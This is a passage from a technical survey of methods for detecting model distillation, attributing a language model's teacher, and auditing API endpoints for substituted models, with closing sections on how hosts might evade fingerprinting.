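| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

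Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than their chat versions, though they also suggest that base models are easier to trick. The second explanation is much more convincing. Each chat version started from its base version's weights, so it had already learned from the same data. Its lower score can't mean that it learned less from rivals. Its developer probably taught it its own name. The score therefore depends heavily on identity training, which a developer who had distilled a rival could easily add.

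Suppose 80% of models trained directly on ChatGPT's replies would claim to be ChatGPT under this kind of pressure, and 50% of models trained only on ordinary web pages would do the same. An examiner who started with a 50% probability of distillation would raise it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. These rates are invented, and the study can't provide real ones because it included no models known to be free of ChatGPT's text.

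A less famous name would be stronger evidence, since fewer web pages contain it. Lee and colleagues noticed that Alibaba's Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, whereas its Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. That difference is harder to explain by web text alone, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba queried Claude itself or used a dataset someone else made with Claude.

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B. An older version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24. As a check, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass through the data to 4.22 after the third. Distillation can therefore raise the score, but so could giving the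 same correct answer in a common format. Phi-4, from a family that Rawat and colleagues cite as an example of distillation, scored only 4.05.

### Word overlap and sentence patterns

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on replies from five open models. They then tried to identify which of the five "teacher" models each "student" copy was trained on, and they could check their answers because they had trained the students themselves. The tasks included summarizing news, answering questions and following instructions.

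Measuring the similarity between a student's text and a teacher's worked little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.52. Checking which teacher best predicted the student's text was also unreliable. Google's Gemma, for example, predicted some summaries from its own student less well than those from other models' students.

Grammatical patterns were more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues labeled each word with its part of speech and found the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts. For example, "a gripping story of" and "the main cause of" have the same pattern (article, adjective, noun, preposition), though they share no content words. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the teachers from these patterns, then tested it on the students' texts. Across seven datasets, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 71%, compared with 20% by chance.

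A classifier that used short word sequences instead of part-of-speech patterns was right 44% to 68% of the time, so words are of some use as evidence. They work much better when a classifier learns which ones distinguish the teachers than when an examiner only measures total overlap. Part-of-speech patterns did better on six of the seven datasets, but often by only a few percentage points.

More recent methods have done better on larger students. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), two students trained on GPT's replies, one built from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B, both resembled GPT more than any other family. Because the students had different base models, a common base can't explain the traits they shared. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested public models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained further by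 other groups. Its method, which needs only text, picked the documented teacher for every model tested. However, both results are closed-set, meaning that each method chose from a fixed list of candidates.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues look for what changed between two versions of a model. If the newer version learned from a particular teacher, it should have become better at predicting that teacher's replies in particular. Their method has four steps:

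1. Send a set of public prompts to every candidate teacher and collect the replies.
2. Give each reply to the suspect model and to an earlier version of it, and calculate each model's loss, the average negative log-probability per token. A lower loss means that the model found the reply more predictable.
3. Subtract the suspect's loss from the earlier version's.
4. Choose the teacher whose replies show the largest average improvement. A second rule instead sorts each teacher's scores from highest to lowest and counts how often each teacher leads at the same rank.

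In symbols, the score for a teacher's reply y to prompt x is:

f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

Here ℓ_S is the suspect's loss and ℓ_R is the earlier version's. Suppose there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Earlier version's loss | Suspect's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Teacher B | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

The suspect model still predicts teacher A's replies better than teacher B's, perhaps because A writes short, simple sentences. But nearly all the improvement in its predictions is on B's replies, which suggests that B was the teacher.

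The examiner needs only text from the teacher models, but for the suspect and its earlier version, the examiner needs the probability each assigns to every token of a supplied text. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for models with public weights, but the examiner would normally need the developer's cooperation for a closed model.

In controlled tests, Rawat and colleagues trained small models on about 1,000 replies from one of three teachers. They kept the 19 students that had improved on math problems and used the method to pick each student's teacher from four candidates. It identified the right teacher for all 19, using prompts that were not in the training data. Using only the student's loss, without the earlier version of the model, identified the right teacher for only about one student in ten. In one set of runs, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

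The method also identified the right teacher among ten candidates for all seven public models in its main real-world test. These were six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, plus s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's replies. That is a good result because the researchers didn't know the exact prompts or training procedures. But all seven models had the same teacher, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would recognize a different teacher.

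The method also depended on R1's reasoning, which DeepSeek makes public. With only R1's final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. OpenAI's service gives users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the method could easily fail to detect that a model was trained on o1's outputs.

Accuracy also depends on the model used for comparison and the instructions given to the teacher. For one student distilled from GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the chat version used for comparison with a base version lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, probably because the base version lacked the student's earlier chat training. When the researchers gave Llama unusual formatting instructions before collecting its replies, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's replies raised this to three.

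### From the likeliest teacher to evidence of distillation

Some candidate teacher always ranks first, so Rawat and colleagues use a separate test to decide whether distillation happened at all. They check whether the gap between the top two candidates' average scores is significantly above a threshold. The same candidate must also rank first on two different sets of prompts.

This test detected six of the seven public models when the threshold for each was set using the other six. It missed s1.1-32B, although R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts. When the researchers removed R1 from the candidates, the test flagged none of the remaining nine.

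The threshold transferred poorly to new teachers. The researchers set it without using any students of a given teacher, then removed that teacher from the list of candidates. The test still identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It also detected only one of seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

All the "innocent" cases in these tests were distilled models whose real teacher was missing from the list. The tests included no models trained without another model's outputs, so the study doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag an independent developer's model. Even for the cases it did test, there were no errors in seven, so the false positive rate could be as high as 35% (at 95% confidence).

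Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose history is disputed, and called the results preliminary:

- **QwQ-32B:** R1 ranked first when they compared this Alibaba model with its preview version. The dates fit, since R1 came out after the preview and before the final model.
- **DeepSeek-R1:** o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The comparison was with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model.
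- **GPT-OSS:** R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest for OpenAI's own open models. OpenAI might have used their outputs, but all of these models might also have picked up traits from o1.

The GPT-OSS result shows how easily a ranking can mislead. If o1 influenced R1, and OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on o1's reasoning, GPT-OSS would resemble R1 without having learned from it, and the method would probably fail to identify o1 as the common source.

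A second test uses o1's habit of writing unusual characters, such as special dashes and symbols. The researchers give a model o1's replies in two forms, one with these characters intact and one with codes in their place. A model that learned o1's habits should favor the original form more strongly than its earlier version does. The gap in loss was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models known to have learned from o1, and at most 0.037 for nine that probably had not.

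For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.937, more than ten times as large as for the known students. The size of the gap depends on the model used for comparison, so a gap ten times as large isn't ten times as much evidence. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.83 against GPT-2 XL but 0.32 against the smaller GPT-OSS. The R1 result is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had a version of the model from just before its reasoning training. One of the study's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. These ties are a reason to want independent replication, though the code is public.

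### Training students for comparison

An examiner can also train models that did and did not learn from the teacher, then check which group the suspect resembles. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, did this with shadow models:

1. Use the teacher's logs to find questions that the suspect's developer sent to it, and collect the teacher's written reasoning for each.
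2. Train 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. All start from the suspect's base model, and each trains on a random half of the questions.
3. Measure how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question, for example by its average log-probability per token.
4. For each question, compare the suspect's value with the averages and spreads of the two groups, and calculate how strongly it favors the distilled group. Add the results.
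5. Do the same for the shadow models, leaving each one out of its own group's average, and see where the suspect's total falls among those of the independent ones.

Suppose that, on one question, the distilled models average −0.9 and the independent ones −1.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the values follow normal distributions and the suspect scores −1.0, the log of the likelihood ratio is:

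λ = ((−1.0 + 1.3)² − (−1.0 + 0.9)²) / (2 × 0.2²) = (0.09 − 0.01) / 0.08 = 1

The answer therefore favors distillation by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. As with Parikh's scores, the examiner shouldn't convert the total into odds. The shadow models provide the p-value instead:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1)

As in dataset inference, the test combines many weak signals. The AUC was only 0.67 on single questions, but over 500 questions the distilled and independent groups didn't overlap. The test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02 and flagged no independent one. With M independent shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1). The test used 50, which gives 1/51, or just under 0.02, so it could not have produced a better result. To reach a p-value of 0.001, the examiner would have to train 999 independent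 shadows.

The experiment used one small teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and suspects built from Llama-3.2-3B. The examiner also needs a great deal of information:

- the logs of the questions the suspect's developer asked
- the suspect's base model and roughly how its developer trained it
- the suspect's probabilities for the teacher's reasoning, or at least its most likely next token at every position

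The last option works without probabilities, but it requires a host that lets the examiner supply the start of a reply and then returns the next token. It needs one request per token, so 500 pieces of reasoning with 200 tokens each would take 100,000 requests.

A more basic problem is that the independent models learned only from reference answers, while a real developer might have trained on reasoning from its own older model or another company's. That reasoning could resemble the teacher's more than the reference answers do, so the test might flag a developer who never used the teacher. To rule this out, the examiner would need a third group of shadow models trained on reasoning from models other than the teacher.

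Paraphrasing the reasoning before training weakened the signal, especially when a different model wrote the paraphrases. With 20 shadow models per group, the test still flagged every suspect model trained on paraphrases at the 5% level, but their totals fell between those of the two groups. Training new shadow models on paraphrased reasoning separated the groups again.

### The accusations of 2026

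The most prominent public accusations rest on a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata traced to specific researchers |
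| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also cites IP addresses and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. All of this is evidence about accounts and queries, and the post reports no tests of the accused companies' models. The post uses "behavioral fingerprinting" to mean recognizing suspicious patterns in customers' requests.

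Later allegations were larger. Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, Anthropic described five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, Begeek reported in *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

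That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models they allegedly used. For example, it alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory describes their targets and routes of access, but cites no comparison between their models' outputs and those of the American models.

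Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later updates. The error may be only in the dates, but outsiders can't check because the agencies haven't published the underlying records.

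Account records are better evidence than a model's behavior of who sent the queries and whether they broke the terms of service, but they don't show what the developer did with the replies. A behavioral test can suggest that a model learned from Claude's text, but not who obtained that text or how. Anthropic has its own logs and access to the accused companies' open models, so it could in principle run a test like Chen and Du's. Training dozens of large shadow models would be very expensive, though.

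Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that, after the advisory, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Neither response addresses the specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) includes no reply from the three companies accused in February. It does report criticism of Anthropic, which had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. That criticism could make Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether the complaint is true.

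### How much ability came from the teacher

Neither account records nor behavioral tests show how much a student's abilities depend on its teacher. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and cite the scale of the campaigns as evidence. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry.

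The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer benefits, because the developer may discard most replies or use them for something other than training. The benefit can also leave little trace in a student's wording. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. A student trained this way could benefit from Claude's judgment without training on any sentences Claude wrote.

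A model can also show a clear trace of a rival's outputs while gaining little from them. In Rawat and colleagues' controlled tests, training on GPT-OSS-120B's replies raised one student's score on a set of math problems from 39.8% to 53.4%, while training on Llama's replies raised another's only from 32.6% to 34.0%. The method correctly identified the teacher in both cases. Measuring the benefit required comparing each student with the same model before distillation. For a commercial model, the fairest comparison would be with a version trained in the same way but without the rival's outputs, and usually only the developer could make that version.

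## How identification fares on deployed services

Laboratory tests usually fix the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the weight precision and the company that runs the model. Parikh also tried the one-word method on services where these vary.

In the first test, ten models hosted by the company DeepInfra answered the questions under random code names. The profiles came from OpenRouter, and the scoring program recorded its guesses before Parikh checked the key. All ten guesses were right, although with so few models the true rate could be as low as 69%. With only the best 20 questions, eight were right. The two hosts were also not fully separate, because OpenRouter sends some of its traffic to DeepInfra, possibly including some of the questions used to build the profiles.

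Parikh then gave 14 models a one-sentence system prompt and tried to match each to its profile among the 94, which contained answers given without a system prompt. Each model answered every question twice.

| System prompt | 10 questions | 20 questions | 31 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% |

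Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points, but collecting four answers to each of the 31 questions brought it back above 90%. Real hidden prompts can be much longer than those tested. For example, a one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, over 100 times as many as for GPT-4o.

### An audit of 96 endpoints

In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints serving 13 open models, for a total of $7.20. The claimed model was the best match at 92 of them. Outsiders don't know what the hosts run, so 92 of 96 isn't an accuracy rate. Even if only one of the four mismatches was a real substitution, the method raised only three false alarms.

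A more sensitive test compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and flagged 22 as different. Eighteen of these still matched the claimed model best, so their hosts probably run it with different settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reasoned on nearly every call at 11 endpoints and never at three others.

Parikh ran the four mismatches twice more and compared their bills with those of other hosts.

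| Claimed model | Best match in three runs | Extra input tokens billed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B each time | 3–5 | Different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 each time | 19 | Probably reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 twice, Mixtral 8x22B once | 12 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 twice, Qwen 3.8 27B once | 79 | Unresolved |

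Billed token counts can help identify a model because models divide text into tokens differently. The Maverick endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages, exactly what hosts of Gemma 4 31B billed. Other hosts of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. A fixed hidden prompt would not explain the differences of 5, 3 and 3 tokens, because it would add the same number each time. Two of the endpoint's three replies also named Gemma 4 as the model. The host told Parikh that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter's list by October 20.

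The Kimi K2.5 endpoint never reasoned, while other hosts' versions always did. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the other hosts, the three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2, an older model without reasoning. The fingerprint therefore can't show whether the endpoint's host had turned reasoning off or was selling Kimi K2 under the newer name.

Billing didn't settle the other two cases. The Mistral endpoint belongs to the model's developer, and the newer Mistral model it most resembled has the same tokenizer and template. Mistral might be serving that model under the old name, or the 12 extra tokens billed might be a prompt that changes the answers. The DeepSeek endpoint's bills fit the claimed model's tokenizer plus a fixed prefix. Two other hosts billed the same number of extra tokens and still matched DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the prefix may not be the cause of the mismatch. But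 the best match changed between runs, so the fingerprint doesn't identify a particular substitute.

### Why equality tests reject honest services

An examiner can also ask whether a service's replies follow the same distribution as those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from both and calculate:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

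Here x and x′ are replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are replies from the service, and E is an average. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, two from the service match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time, so D is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the distributions were identical, D would be zero.

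The examiner can shuffle the replies between the groups many times to see how large D gets by chance. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1.

The test compares outputs rather than weights. If an honest host adds a prompt that changes the replies, the two output distributions differ and rejecting equality is correct, but the rejection is not evidence of a different model.

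In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompts of five small models and measured how often identification tests rejected them. When the prompt was a single space, model equality testing rejected three of the five. Across three prompts, it rejected 10 of 15 cases (67%). RUT, which ranks a service's replies among those from a local copy, rejected eight (53%). Such changes are common, since token counts at 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints didn't fit the model's official template. Some of the 11 flagged Llama endpoints may therefore have been running the right weights.

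AgentProv instead records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email. It rejected only one of the 15 cases (7%) and still separated all 630 pairs of different models. A full audit takes 1,000 queries. The test of added prompts included no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

The software that runs a model can also cause false results, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests. Small configuration changes made the test reject some models.

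*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by setting its threshold on many legitimate configurations:

1. Use the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each reply is, in standard deviations from what the model would expect.
2. Find the temperature that brings the average for all the replies closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings.
3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
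4. Compare the count with a threshold that at most 5% of honest audits exceed under any of the 16 to 19 configurations tried.

API-TAIL's highest false alarm rate on 26 apparently honest endpoints was 6.9%. When a host replaced 10% of replies, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the cases compared, model equality testing and RUT never detected the replacement, with thresholds set on the same configurations. But API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, and in one setting it never detected an earlier release of the same model.

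### Unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer access to models in regions where the models' developers don't. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised. Not all of these mismatches look like attempts to save money, since one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5.

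The researchers tested LLMmap on six services whose real models they knew. Three served the model they advertised, and three served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. For model equality testing, the corresponding rates were 5% and 19%. The three substitutions were modeled on ones the audit seemed to have found, so error rates may differ for other substitutions.

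Model equality testing also found differences between the resellers and the official services in most of its comparisons. In 35% of comparisons, the reseller's response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's. Both results show that the services behaved differently, but neither identifies which model the reseller was running.

Benchmark scores contradicted some of the fingerprints. At two resellers, LLMmap identified the model sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult math test. The resellers were more likely running a stronger model that LLMmap misidentified. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored just 3% on AIME in their own test.

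A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee that customers get the performance they paid for. LLMmap confirmed Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at the official service. The researchers guess that the resellers had reduced or disabled its reasoning.

### Long conversations

A model's replies also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies a reseller that sends the first four turns to the claimed model and the rest to a cheaper one. This would save 52% to 61% of the cost of an eight-turn conversation, because the customer's software resends the whole history with every message, which makes later turns more expensive.

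The cheaper model adopts the style of the earlier replies, which makes it harder to detect. A text classifier detected DeepSeek 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Rewriting the earlier replies in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's, so style must be at least part of the cause. The detection rate fell much less when the claimed model was GPT-6.1 Sol.

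Asking for random numbers still exposed every substitute, but it also raised false alarms. With a threshold based on fresh conversations, the test flagged the real Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the real Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Gemma's most common random digit had changed from 3 to 7. Model equality testing with fresh references rejected all nine real models in most repetitions.

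Tian's solution, called LINEUP, is to send the same history to the official model four times and rank the service's reply among the results. A classifier scores how much each reply resembles the claimed model's writing. If there are no ties, the p-value for one turn is:

u = (L + V) / 5

L is the number of official replies with lower scores than the service's reply, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, all five ranks are equally likely, whatever the history. Ranking last once is weak evidence because an honest service does so a fifth of the time, so the examiner combines several turns by calculating −2 Σ ln u. Four u values of 0.1 give 18.4, above the 5% threshold of 15.5.

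In tests on two closed models, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and 81% of those with a substitute model after four turns. Collecting the 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. An ordinary classifier detected 77% of substitutes when its threshold was set using honest conversations recorded at the same time, so LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need such a collection. Timing still matters, because the test flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations when Tian collected the official replies two to four days late.

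### Anonymous models

Some developers release models under code names before announcing them, so there is no claimed identity to test. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, proposes four stages:

1. Find archived pages that show what the service declared at launch.
2. Compare its context length, output limit and other settings with the platform's catalog.
3. Send the same short and long texts to the anonymous model and each candidate, and compare the input token counts. If the models share a tokenizer and differ only by a fixed hidden prompt, the gap should be constant.
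4. Use behavior, such as how the model handles images, as supporting evidence.

Xi tried this on Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026. Comparing context lengths and output limits narrowed 422 models to six. Ox Alpha's token counts always differed from those of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 by 75. Three unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant differences on short texts, but not on long ones. Measurements from August 23 pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and three days later the developer, Z.ai, announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

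This was the only complete blind test, and Xi had not registered a prediction before the announcement. The protocol also allows the answer "cannot attribute", which Xi gave for a model called Aurora, whose context length was too common to narrow the list.

### A threshold fixed in advance

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts can show that two models belong to the same family. Chen scored each pair of models by the share of 30 texts on which the difference between their token counts took its most common value. Chen used 12 pairs to choose a threshold of 0.725, then tested another 12 pairs without changing it.

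The scores perfectly separated the first 12 pairs, with models from the same family scoring at least 0.79 and unrelated ones at most 0.53. In the second group, only six of the 12 pairs gave enough data (50% coverage), because of rate limits, account restrictions and services that didn't report token counts. Chen treated the other six as missing data, not as evidence that the models differed. Among the usable pairs, the method recognized two of the four from the same family, a sensitivity of 50% with a 95% interval of 15% to 85%. It made no false matches, but only two of the usable pairs were unrelated.

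The two missed pairs were Qwen3.8 models, which scored 0.54, and DeepSeek V4 models, which scored 0.43. Lowering the threshold enough to catch both would also have flagged at least one unrelated pair from the first group. Models in the same family can have different tokenizers or templates, so token counts are better evidence of shared serving software than of shared weights. Xi's test happened to involve a family for which the method works well, since GLM-5.3 Flash and GLM-5.2 had a perfect score in Chen's first group.

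Freezing the threshold exposed this problem, whereas adjusting it to fit the second group could have hidden it. But a frozen threshold can still be unsuitable for new conditions, as the false alarms in Tian's long conversations show. Before freezing the threshold, the examiner needs to set it using honest services with prompts, settings and conversation lengths similar to the suspect's.

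## What happens when the host tries to avoid identification

A host who expects a test can alter inputs before they reach the model, alter or filter its answers, refuse some queries, or retrain the model. Most of these measures also make the service worse or more expensive to run. They are therefore best judged by how far detection falls for a given loss of quality, but many studies measure only the drop in detection.

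### Labels without probabilities, and noisy answers

A classifier's host can return labels without probabilities, which blocks some identification methods but not others. According to Godinot and colleagues, IPGuard needs only labels, while Peng and colleagues' universal perturbations need probabilities. SAC is only partly blocked, since it can still detect copies from labels alone if the copies keep the source's classes.

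A host may gain even less by returning one label instead of several. Maho and colleagues compared services that returned the top one, three or five labels. With 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5%, their method detected 91.1%, 90.3% and 88.2% of variants, so detection fell slightly as the services returned more labels. They explain that their distance measure has to estimate 4 probabilities for one label but 36 for five, and 100 answers are too few to estimate 36 well. Extra labels do help an examiner who already has every possible variant and works by elimination. With five labels, one picture was enough to name the original model in 90% of cases, whereas with one label it rarely was. But elimination never took more than five pictures, so hiding the other labels only makes this examiner send a few more.

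Adding noise to its answers lets the host disrupt mainly those fingerprints that are close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the logits can flip a label. If the noise varies between requests, repeating each query removes most of its effect.

### Altered pictures

Maho and colleagues also tested hosts that alter every picture before classifying it. All the alterations were already known as defenses against adversarial examples. An honest host might use them for security, so finding them on a service is not evidence of concealment.

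Compression hid few models. Changing the colors or contrast hid most models from IPGuard but few from tests with ordinary photographs. Only averaging over nearby inputs weakened both kinds of test. In this method, the host classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label.

Averaging is most likely to erase a boundary fingerprint where the boundary is irregular. As a toy example, suppose the source labels a picture "dog" only when its texture is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the fingerprint has a texture of 0.15. If noise spreads copies of the fingerprint evenly between −0.05 and 0.35, only a quarter of them stay in the "dog" range, and the majority label becomes "cat". If the source instead labeled every texture above 0.1 "dog", 62.5% of the copies would keep the label and the fingerprint would survive.

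When the host uses averaging, IPGuard's detection rate is 26%, compared with 49% for randomly chosen photographs and 79% for a mix of 30% correctly classified and 70% misclassified photographs. This defense requires more computing, because the version tested classified 100 noisy copies of each picture.

It is less clear how much accuracy a host must give up to avoid identification, because the published detection rates combine mild and strong versions of each change. Maho and colleagues allowed a 15% relative loss, which would let a classifier's accuracy fall from 80% to 68%, a drop few paying customers would accept.

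### Screening out unnatural queries

Methods such as TRAP, ProFLingo and RoFL fingerprint language models with optimized strings of tokens that hardly resemble anything a person would type. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tests whether a host could recognize and refuse such queries. The host has the model's weights and knows the published method, but not the owner's secret prompts.

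One study tested whether a host could screen out fingerprinting prompts, using 128 from ProFLingo and 128 from RoFL on two models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. Screening stopped essentially all the prompts from both methods, with almost no loss in the models' scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, math, science and trivia. Even a weaker screen stopped about 90% of the RoFL prompts on the larger model. RoFL's prompts were also almost perfectly distinguishable from real users' messages, so the result doesn't depend on benchmark questions being tidier than ordinary messages.

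Nasery and colleagues didn't test TRAP, but its suffixes come from the same kind of search. The problem is hard to fix because the search makes the desired answer more probable without accounting for how natural the prompt looks.

LLMPrint's prompts did better when Hu and colleagues tested them against two published screening tools, with 95% getting past one and 81% past the other. Using only the text of the replies to the remaining prompts, LLMPrint still detected at least 92% of Llama-3-8B's fine-tuned derivatives, compared with 94% without screening. It can work without some prompts because it relies on the total across 300 of them. The prompts may also look more natural because each begins with an ordinary English request. However, Hu and colleagues set one of the screens to accept 99.9% of a sample of exam questions, and a host willing to refuse more customers could block more prompts.

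If a service rejects every fingerprint prompt, the examiner should record the test as inconclusive rather than count each refusal as a failed match, because the refusals don't show that the service's model is independent.

### Questions that look like ordinary use

Natural questions are harder to screen out because blocking them also blocks customers who ask them. A list of forbidden questions offers little protection, since an examiner can reword them. In their study of LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues therefore simulated a host that filters whole categories of replies.

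The filter replaced two of the most informative kinds of reply for LLMmap, those that name a model or developer and those that refuse harmful requests. The host substituted either a fixed sentence or the answer of another, randomly chosen model. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than 50%. The other models' answers lowered accuracy more because they were evidence for the wrong model, while the fixed sentence only removed evidence.

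Pasquini and colleagues recovered about the original accuracy by replacing the blocked categories of question with other kinds. Everyday requests, which gave LLMmap about 90% accuracy in sets of 30, are even harder to block because honest users send the same ones.

Filtering also does more harm as the number of categories grows. The simulated filter flagged any reply that mentioned a developer's name, so a customer who asked about Google's history could lose a correct answer. Refusals are an essential safety feature, so a host can't stop giving them just because their wording is recognizable. Pasquini and colleagues compare language models with operating systems, which can be identified from incidental details of their network traffic. Developers could standardize those details without affecting what the system does, but a language model is identified from its answers, which are the service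 itself.

The researchers conclude that fingerprinting is probably unavoidable for a model that stays useful. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that a host can't avoid identification by blocking particular questions. They didn't test a host that rewrites every reply.

### Rewording replies and changing the sampling

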